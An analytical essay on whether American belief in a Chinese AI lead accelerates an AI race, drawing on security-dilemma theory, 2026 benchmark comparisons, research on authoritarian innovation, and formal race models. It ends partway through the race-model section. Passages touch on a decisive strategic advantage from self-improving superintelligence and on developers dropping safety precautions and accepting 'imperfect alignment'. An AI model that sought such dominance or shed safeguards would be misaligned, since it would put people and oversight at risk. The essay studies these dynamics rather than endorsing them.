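# Does the belief that authoritarian states lead in technology speed up the AI race?

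## What the claim says and what would show it to be true

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence. Their companies compete to build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. China is also an authoritarian state, one without free competition for power, and Americans who worry about its progress in AI often mention this. Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, titled a newspaper column *America Risks Falling Behind Communist China in the AI Development Race* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects more examples from both American parties. Vice President J.D. Vance has said that a pause for safety could leave Americans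 "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Some critics think that such warnings themselves do harm. They argue that people who believe an authoritarian rival leads in technology will develop AI faster, or with fewer precautions, than they otherwise would. If the rival reacts the same way, the two are in an AI race, a competition in which each side speeds up because of what it believes the other is doing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) gave an early version of this worry. It warned of "mistaken sprints", crash programmes that a country starts because it is wrong about its rival, as the United States was about the Soviet "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

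*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) covers both the risks of an actual AI race and the risks of the race narrative, the public claim that one's country is in an AI race it must win. The narrative and the race are different, because a country could talk a lot about a race while doing little to compete, or the reverse.

### Three links

For the claim to be true, three things have to happen in order:

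1. People come to believe that an authoritarian rival is ahead or closing in.
2. That belief reaches the people who decide, such as ministers, legislators, generals and the heads of AI companies.
3. Those people then speed up, or drop a precaution, when they would not have done so otherwise.

The causal chain from belief to a faster race can fail at any step. Millions of voters might believe that China leads without any laboratory changing a release date. A president might sincerely believe it and sign an order that he would have signed anyway. The claim is hard to test mainly because nobody can observe what a government would have done if its leaders had believed something else.

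The belief can start a race whether or not it is true. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from their actual situation. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), makes the same point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people. He thinks the real rate of progress matters less for stability between states than what leaders believe about it. The perceived lead (who people think is ahead) therefore needs separate treatment from the capability gap (the actual difference in technical strength between the leader and the laggard).

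The belief's accuracy does matter for judging the race afterwards. The Bulletin article uses the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that fits badly with a state's real security situation. It also concedes that some sprints are justified and that some mistaken ones do little damage.

Dropping a precaution can mean cutting the testing time before a release, repealing a reporting rule, or deciding never to write one. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that states should give up safety oversight because it would make them lose the lead. The US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, stated this trade-off openly when he told the military to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims do not quite match its users' aims.

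People also disagree about whether extra speed is bad. Sarah Kreps argues that the dangerous period is the long one before AGI arrives, when rivals are guessing at each other's strength, and that moving through it quickly and fairly openly could be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the pace itself is dangerous because developers under pressure cut corners. Someone could agree with Kreps and still accept that fear of China makes the United States go faster.

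### Three beliefs that people run together

"China is winning" can mean that China is ahead now, that it will overtake the United States, or that its form of government is better at technology. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang touched on all three within a day. Huang told the Financial Times that China would win, and gave cheaper energy and looser rules as the reasons. That comes close to saying that the Chinese system suits AI better, though a democracy can also have cheap power and few rules. Hours later, Huang said in a Nvidia statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America", as Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks* reported.

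A person can hold any one of these three beliefs without the other two, and the writer Dan Wang treats them separately. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), he puts the American laboratories six to nine months ahead. He used to think China was nonetheless better placed for the long run because, as an "engineering state", it could concentrate resources on huge projects, but he has moved away from that view over the past year.

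The distinction matters because the beliefs should lead to different behaviour. A government that thinks it is behind needs to catch up. If it thinks it is ahead but about to lose the lead, slowing the rival down may look as good as speeding up at home. A politician who admires the rival's system may want to copy it, by removing rules or by having the state direct research. Evidence about one of these reactions is weak evidence about the others. Most of the American warnings are about being overtaken. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", which implies that the US is ahead.

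Some people also believe that an authoritarian government would do terrible things with powerful AI, regardless of who leads now. Jervis gives a reason to expect this belief to matter. Losing sovereignty is the worst thing that can happen to a state, and people fear it less when the winner resembles them. Large differences in values therefore intensify every other fear. American officials would speak differently about a Chinese lead than about a French lead of the same size.

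### How fear feeds on itself

The security dilemma is the standard account of how frightened rivals drive each other on. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind, even if neither wanted a contest. Jervis gives the example of a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to extend a railway from Quetta, in British India, to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build a line. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if only Britain built, and Russia would gain a considerable offensive one if only Russia built. If both built, the lines would cancel out and the money would be wasted, but Britain would still be better off than if Russia had built alone. On balance, building was therefore the better choice for Britain.

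Jervis points out that W. G. Nicholson, who wrote the memorandum, never considered the case in which neither country builds, which would have cost nothing. Nicholson also calls the British railway defensive and the Russian one offensive, though both lead to the same place. An officer in St Petersburg could have written the same memorandum with the names swapped. If Britain builds its railway, the Russian officer sees a line that can carry troops towards his frontier, and his case for building becomes stronger. If Russia then builds, British officials take the new line as proof that they were right to worry, and one of them proposes a garrison.

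Jervis thinks this spiral of mutual fear speeds up when leaders cannot imagine that anyone is afraid of them. At a Senate hearing in 1949 on the treaty that founded NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear it. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection to the treaty would show that the Soviet Union was planning aggression.

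The participants in a spiral can all be rational. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of Jervis's "spiral model". But Stephen Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds on itself, and warns that spirals have different causes and solutions. Evidence that the United States and China were provoking each other to escalate would not show why they were doing so.

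Nicholson's argument also does not depend on a Russian lead. It holds even if Russia has laid no track. Fear of what a rival might do is enough, so the security dilemma could produce an AI race in which a perceived lead played no part.

AI may be especially prone to this kind of fear. Kreps notes that a rival's progress is in datasets, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders cannot count the way they count missiles. The Bulletin article cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who worries that AI advances are fairly easy to fake, so a country could exhaust itself chasing a capability its rival never had. Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that the race metaphor creates the dilemma. Each country sees the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent, then treats each new round of spending as evidence that the race was real.

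### What a lead would be worth

How much anyone should fear a rival's lead depends on what the rival could do with it. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes Dan Wang on how a country might gain such an advantage. An AI far beyond human ability might cripple an enemy's military command through cyberattacks, or might keep improving itself until no other country could catch up. Wang doubts that a lead would be decisive, because Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely behind. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, doubts it too, because a state with well-protected nuclear weapons would remain very hard to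 conquer or coerce.

American officials had the same disagreement when they debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents held that the country's margin of safety was wide enough for it to survive a Russian lead. Supporters thought that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides could agree on how likely a Russian lead was and still want opposite policies.

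### Other reasons to hurry

Four other explanations are consistent with much the same headlines. We can separate them by asking what the person in charge would do if they learned from reliable evidence that China had fallen years behind. If the claim is right, we would expect that person to relax a little, or at least restore a precaution they had dropped.

High stakes alone might make people want to race, whoever they think leads today. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a "strategic monopoly" in which one state's AI overturns even the nuclear balance and gives that state control over its rivals' fate. Anyone who expects that may find even a small chance of coming second unacceptable. This is the hardest alternative to tell apart from the claim because the two can work together, since a narrow gap frightens people more when they think the winner will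 take everything.

Companies would also still have commercial reasons to race if they learned that authoritarian states do not lead in technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race to AGI is in practice between companies, most of them American. Brundage likewise blames fierce competition between companies for the corner-cutting already under way. If that is right, a laboratory's release dates should follow its competitors' launches more closely than they follow news from China.

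Leaders may also speed up to press an advantage they believe they already have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump insisting that "we are leading China, and all others". For a leader with this motive, reports of Chinese weakness would be a reason to go faster. The claim predicts the opposite, so this is one of the easier alternatives to test.

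The last possibility is that people cite the rivalry to justify a choice they have already made. A company that dislikes a safety rule can argue that the rule helps China. Axios read Huang's warning partly as frustration with calls for regulation, and Arbel and Tokson call the race a "convenient alibi" for laboratories that give safety low priority. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies invoking the rivalry in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. This explanation is more likely if the decision came before the talk of China, or if the talk stays the same whatever China does. Private remarks are useful evidence because people have less reason to perform in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites an Axios account in which President Biden's senior aides said privately that they weighed every move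 by whether it kept China from getting there first.

The belief can affect the race even when the people promoting it use it only as an excuse. A lobbyist who does not believe that authoritarian states lead in technology may convince a senator that they do. If the senator then votes on the basis of that belief, the vote would count in favour of the claim.

### What each kind of evidence can show

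Jervis returned to the problem of motive in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001). The same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss, so behaviour alone rarely reveals which it was, and historians have to go to the archives. Even there Jervis did not expect a clear answer. Several causes may be present at once, each strong enough to produce the result, in which case taking one away changes nothing. For AI, most of the relevant archives are still closed, and researchers have to piece the answer together from weaker material:

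- Capability measurements can show who is ahead, and so whether a belief is accurate. They contain nothing about who holds the belief or acts on it.
- Formal models work out what rational rivals would do under stated assumptions about the gap, the stakes and what each side knows. Whether real governments resemble those rivals is outside the mathematics.
- Experiments and strategy games can change the perceived gap while holding everything else fixed, which makes them the most direct test of cause and effect. The players, though, are not risking a country.
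- Surveys show how many people think China leads and whether those people favour racing. A correlation between the two could run in either direction, and the public does not set release dates.
- In historical cases, researchers can sometimes compare what leaders believed with what was true. The cases are few, and people remember the dramatic ones.
- Studies of how the belief spreads can trace who repeats it and who gains from it, but they seldom show who is sincere.
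- The record of decisions shows what governments and companies did, when, and with what stated reasons. It cannot show what they would have done if they had thought China was far behind.

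## Measurements of who is ahead, and whether the form of government explains it

On most public benchmarks from 2026, the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by three to eight months. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators give to every model and score in the same way. Scores mean little on their own, so evaluators often express the gap in months by counting the time between a Chinese model and the first American model to reach its score.

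### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale to compare models from different years. Every model at the top of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI instead compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Chinese laboratories made most of the leading open-weight models this year, so the gap between the countries has probably narrowed.

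The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. CAISI borrowed its method from school testing, where examiners use one set of results to work out both how able each student is and how hard each question is. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

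pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these abilities to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, then put them on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. DeepSeek's closest American match was GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

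Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for another Chinese model. GLM-5.2 came out in June and performed about as well as an OpenAI model from December. Its hacking skills matched those of a model that Anthropic, another American company, had released in February.

The most recent figures, from 3 December, are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier. China is therefore ahead by about three months among models that anyone can download.

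### Why the numbers disagree

DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American leaders, where CAISI found eight. A few of the scores that CAISI measured help to explain the difference:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Advanced school mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real public code | 81% | 74% |
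| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The two models score similarly on the first three tests, which are public. The mathematics problems are also now too easy to separate good models from each other. The gap is wider on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, whose tasks the testers do not publish. Public questions may have been in a model's training data, or its developer may have tuned it to do well on that kind of question. This can't fully explain the gap, because the hacking test is also public and DeepSeek did badly on it.

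There is some reason to doubt CAISI's impartiality, because its evaluations of Chinese models respond to President Trump's AI Action Plan and it describes advancing American leadership in AI as part of its work. However, it committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. *How far behind are open models?* also found the pattern when it compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models lagged by eight to ten months on the private benchmarks and four to six months on the public ones.

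Which country appears to be ahead also depends on the skill being measured, as the reaction to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 showed. The day after its release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited a ranking of text answers on the site Arena, where Kimi ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

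*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, came out a week after the release. The testers had the model attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any code. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

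Both results could be right, because writing an answer that people like and carrying out a long attack are different skills. But Kimi K3 was also less surprising than the headlines suggested. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that Kimi beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. *On Kimi K3* notes that the model's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. People's idea of who was ahead seems to have changed much more that week than the capability gap did.

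The measured lag also depends heavily on the date. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure. The 93-day lag in early December is those 64 days plus the 29 that had passed since. A lag measured this way grows by a day each day until the next strong Chinese release, then drops suddenly.

Rankings are just as unstable, and a politician could truthfully describe the same model as second in the world or as 13th. On the day Kimi K3.1 Pro became available, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it had scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists it fourth. By 4 December, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) had it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. *月之暗面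 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reported that it came 13th on Agent Arena, which judges models by how well they carry out real users' tasks.

Percentages are the least helpful way to state the gap between American and Chinese AI. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at about 9% in May and 3% in October. If these figures were comparable, the gap would have tripled between March and May and then shrunk back, which is unlikely. The two groups probably used different scales, and a 3% difference in score doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months or a fixed difference in what models can do.

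A China Daily article quotes Chinese experts on their country's weaknesses, although a state newspaper might be expected to play up Chinese success. Yu Xiaohui, who used to run a government research academy, names demanding reasoning and original innovation as weak points. The article also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who says China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind. Epoch never measured a gap above 14 months after 2023, so Zhang's earlier figure looks too high.

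The belief that China has the best AI models today is wrong on every broad index, though some individual tests support it. People who think China is a few months behind are right. The belief that China will overtake the United States is harder to judge. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models were six to ten months behind in hacking skills through most of 2025, and only four to seven months behind this year. If the lag kept shrinking, it would eventually disappear.

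China's recent progress might not continue, because catching up can be easier than going ahead. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's models, which means training its own model on their outputs, The Decoder reported. Kratsios is not a neutral party. If the accusation is true, some of China's progress depends on learning from American models, and that method would stop working once China drew level.

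All these comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A company that holds a model back for six months will look six months further behind than it is, and outsiders cannot tell which country this favours.

### Chips, money and people

Training and running AI takes many specialised chips, and here the American lead is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain, and trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Chinese laboratories have still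 stayed within months of the frontier, which suggests that they use their chips well, benefit from American work, or both.

The United States also leads in private investment, with $285.9 billion in the 2026 AI Index. This measure favours the American system, because much of the money in China comes from the state. Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), estimated that Chinese government funds invested about $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That total, covering more than two decades, is still less than the latest American figure for private investment.

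China does better in research output. According to Caixin Global's account of the AI Index, China produced 41% of top papers, although American organisations still produced more notable models than Chinese ones, 50 to 30. China also received almost 70% of all AI patents granted worldwide in 2023, according to the 2025 edition of the index. But patents are a poor guide to strength, because a government can reward inventors for filing them whether or not anyone uses the invention.

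Which country leads in AI researchers depends on whether one counts where they come from or where they work. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked at American institutions and 28% at Chinese ones. Much of the American lead therefore depends on people who grew up in China. These figures are four years old, and the share working in China had been rising.

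Adoption is split in a similar way. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world's total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. American factories installed about 34,000. But Microsoft estimated that about 28% of working-age Americans were using generative AI in late 2025, compared with about 16% of people in China, though it may be undercounting in China, where its products have a small presence. Chinese models are also popular with programmers abroad. China Daily reports that a small DeepSeek model was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. OpenRouter's users care a lot about price, so the ranking is stronger evidence of low prices than of better technology.

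### What little is public about military AI

Generals and defence ministers care most about whose military AI is better, but nobody outside government can make that comparison because armed forces do not publish benchmark scores for their targeting systems or drones. Researchers have had to work from purchasing records instead. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020. They estimated that the military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. Secret contracts would not appear in those records, and money spent is a weak guide to whether the equipment works.

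The government hacking tests come closest to a public measure of something an army could use, but they leave out most of what makes an attack hard. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. A good commercial model may also be of little use to an army whose units cannot share data or whose officers do not trust it. So the claim that China leads in military AI is hard to either support or refute. That probably helps the claim persist, because no new benchmark can disprove it.

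### Why authoritarian rule might help, and why it might hurt

The belief that authoritarian states are better at developing technology is called the "authoritarian advantage" thesis. Its defenders usually start with the state's role as a customer. A government that wants to watch its citizens will buy a lot of facial-recognition software, and its orders pay for research that private buyers might not fund. The police can also share their surveillance video with the firms they hire, which can use it to train their software. Few democracies would allow this on the same scale.

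The state can direct capital too. Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman found that China's government funds invested across more of the country than private funds did, and backed firms whose earlier performance looked weaker. Private investors often followed with their own money. Finally, authoritarian governments have few veto points (places where a court, a legislature or a local objector can block a decision). This lets the leadership get a power station built quickly next to a data centre if it wants one.

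Each of these has a drawback. A state that collects a lot of data also censors heavily. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so developers have to spend time making their models avoid forbidden subjects. Researchers who cannot discuss some topics freely may also find it harder to question their superiors about others.

Officials who fear punishment hide bad news, which makes it harder to direct capital well. Luis Martínez measured something close to this in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022). He compared countries' official growth figures with how much brighter the countries had become at night in satellite images. For the same increase in light, authoritarian governments reported more growth than democracies, and Martínez estimated that they overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. If officials inflate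 figures for the whole economy, they may also mislead ministers about the progress of a national chip programme.

The lack of veto points also makes it easier to do damage quickly, because Chinese regulators can take actions that would keep an American regulator in court for years. In November 2020 they stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before what would have been the largest listing in history. They later fined its sister company Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, and restricted private tutoring, games and ride-hailing.

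### The evidence from facial recognition

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman have done the most to bring data to these arguments. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), they studied whether access to government data helps Chinese facial-recognition firms develop products for commercial customers.

The effect of data is hard to isolate because a firm with a police contract also gets money, a reputation and perhaps political friends, and it may have won the contract because it was already a good firm. The study therefore compared contracts with police forces that had many surveillance cameras, where contractors could see a lot of video, to contracts with forces that had few. Both kinds of contract bring money and prestige, but only the first brings much data. The study counted the software products each firm released before and after it won its contract. Firms with data-rich contracts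 went on to develop substantially more commercial software than firms with data-poor ones.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), which the three wrote with Andrew Kao, connects this to political control. They combined records of almost three million Chinese government contracts with news reports of protests. After unrest, local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology and high-resolution cameras. The purchases seem to have helped suppress protests. Good weather normally brings more people out to protest, but it did so less in places that had already bought a lot of the technology. The firms that won these contracts released about 49% more software products over the next two years and became more likely to export.

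A third paper by the same four authors, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), counted 201 international deals in which China exported facial-recognition technology, against 128 for the United States. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, above all during years of domestic unrest. They showed no such preference for China when buying other advanced technologies, or for the United States when buying AI.

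This is good evidence that a repressive state and an AI industry can help each other. It goes against the older idea that dictators must choose between control and innovation, at least in this industry. But facial recognition is close to an ideal case for the thesis, because the state is the biggest customer and the software learns from police video. A company training a language model needs text, computer code and chips, and has almost no use for street footage. None of the three papers tested whether surveillance contracts help anyone build a frontier model.

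These studies also can't isolate the effect of authoritarian rule, because every Chinese firm in them operates under the same regime. Comparing the firms shows only how much a data-rich contract helps. A democracy could in principle provide some of the same benefit by giving companies access to public data such as medical scans, with the patients' consent. The only finding that really depends on the regime is the one in *AI-tocracy* that fear of protest drives the purchases. Even there, firms did better after getting contracts than before, which doesn't show that they did better than they would have in a freer China.

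### Smart authoritarianism and lenient regulation

Many scholars had expected China to stall because they thought innovation needs secure property, open debate and freedom from arbitrary power. In *Autocracy 2.0* (2025), the political scientist Jennifer Lind argues that they underestimated how well autocrats can adapt. Under what she calls "smart authoritarianism", a regime gives up some control in return for growth. It pays for education and research, leaves room for private companies and foreign ideas, and prefers quiet forms of repression to mass violence. Singapore showed that this could work in a small country before China did it in a very large one.

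Lind argues that a smart authoritarian government can innovate well enough to compete with the United States. People sometimes cite work like hers as proof that dictatorships innovate better, but that is a stronger claim than she makes. In her account, China succeeded largely by avoiding the authoritarian practices that hurt innovation, which is an odd basis for saying that authoritarianism is the advantage. Her account also leaves open what happens if a leader stops avoiding those practices, as some people think Xi Jinping has.

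In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Zhang says she thinks China's many AI rules offer the public little protection, and that their main effect is to show companies and local officials that the government wants the industry to grow. She notes that foreigners often conclude instead that the rules hold companies back. The state also invests in AI firms and buys from them, so it is hardly a detached regulator. Zhang expects this leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, and to raise the risk of serious accidents.

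But Zhang's earlier book, *High Wire* (2024), gives reason to doubt that this leniency is permanent. It explains the crackdown on Ant and Alibaba as one phase of a cycle. In its account, power is concentrated at the top, and lower officials follow the leadership's signals. They ignore problems while the leadership wants growth. Once the leadership becomes alarmed, every agency rushes to show that it is being strict, and the leadership has to ease off again when the economy suffers. If that is right, China's light regulation of AI could end abruptly after one bad accident. An American who wants to scrap safety rules to match China would be copying a temporary phase of Chinese policy.

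### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks much of this debate wrongly focuses on who invents a technology first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain lasting power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, mainly by spreading it through the whole economy. His cases include the decades before the First World War, when Germany led in the science-based chemical industry but the United States overtook the other great powers in productivity. Ding credits America's ability to train many ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought new machinery into one industry after another.

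Ding applied the idea to China in *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023). From the dozens of indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, he separated those about creating new technology from those about adopting it. China's average rank was 13.8 for creating technology and 47.2 for adopting it. People who judge China by its papers, patents and famous companies will therefore tend to overrate it. Ding points out that observers made a similar mistake with the Soviet Union, which did impressive science while its factories were slow to adopt new methods.

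Ding's argument is a strong reply to the authoritarian advantage thesis on one point. State purchasing and directed capital can push a few chosen technologies to a high level, but they do little to make a small accountancy firm in a provincial city change its software. However, Ding's figures are from 2020, and China's robot installations since then are evidence against a general inability to adopt technology. Perhaps China spreads machinery through its factories faster than software through its offices. Free or cheap AI models could help it spread software too.

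If, as Ding argues, the benefits of AI come over decades as companies reorganise themselves around it, then being three or eight months behind with the best model matters very little. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself rapidly would disagree, because then a few months could be decisive. The measurements don't show which view is right.

### What a strong Chinese AI sector can show

China is authoritarian and good at AI, but this is very weak evidence that its form of government caused its success. China also has 1.4 billion people, a huge number of engineers, the world's largest manufacturing sector and a domestic market closed to many American competitors. (The last is a government policy, but democracies protect their industries too.) Most other authoritarian states have no frontier AI companies, and neither do most democracies. With only two countries near the front, almost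 any difference between them could be the explanation.

Comparisons across many countries don't support the thesis either. *Does Democracy Cause Innovation?* (Yanrong Gao, Leizhen Zang and colleagues, 2017) studied patents in 156 countries from 1964 to 2010. Democracies innovated more on average, but countries that became democratic did not innovate more as a result. This counts against both the view that freedom produces technology and the view that dictatorship does. Patents have the weaknesses already mentioned, and the data end before modern AI.

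Taiwan is a useful case because it changed its form of government while its industry was growing. TSMC, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, was founded with government money in 1987, the year Taiwan ended 38 years of martial law. TSMC became the world leader under democracy. State support clearly mattered in Taiwan, and it continued to matter after authoritarian rule ended.

Even DeepSeek, the company that did most to convince Americans that the Chinese system works, fits the thesis badly. It grew out of a private hedge fund in Hangzhou, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for the research with the fund's money. The Chinese state educated many of DeepSeek's researchers and left the company alone long enough to succeed, but did not choose it as a national champion in advance.

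The American lead doesn't prove that democracy helps, either. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China and restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers. If China had the same chips and were still eight months behind, its form of government would be a more plausible explanation for the gap.

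## What formal models of technology races predict

The best American AI models are a few months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out whether a small lead makes rivals careful or reckless. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

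In most of these models, rivals take the biggest risks when they are hostile and know the race is close. More information helps in some models but not in others, and few of them include the possibility that a country is wrong about who is ahead.

### Capability minus safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that many later papers start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

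score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect the risk, because the losers never finish.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. At enmity 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

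The range of capabilities, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team gains at most one point by skipping every precaution. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, that point rarely decides the race, but if they range from 0 to 0.1, it nearly always does.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and capabilities range from 0 to 2.

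If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, which is ε/2 here. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, or s at enmity 1, so the expected gain is εs/2. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/2. The loss is bigger than the gain whenever s is below 1, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is 0%.

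The risk is higher if each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, because a weak team knows it will probably lose unless it cuts safety. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at half its capability. If the rival does this, the rival's score is also half its capability, and a team with capability x and safety s wins with probability x − s. At enmity 1, a team gets something only if it wins and its AI works, so its expected payoff is s(x − s), which is highest when s = x/2. The more capable team always wins because both teams follow the same rule. On average, the better of two teams has a capability of 4/3 and so a safety level of 2/3, which makes the risk 33%.

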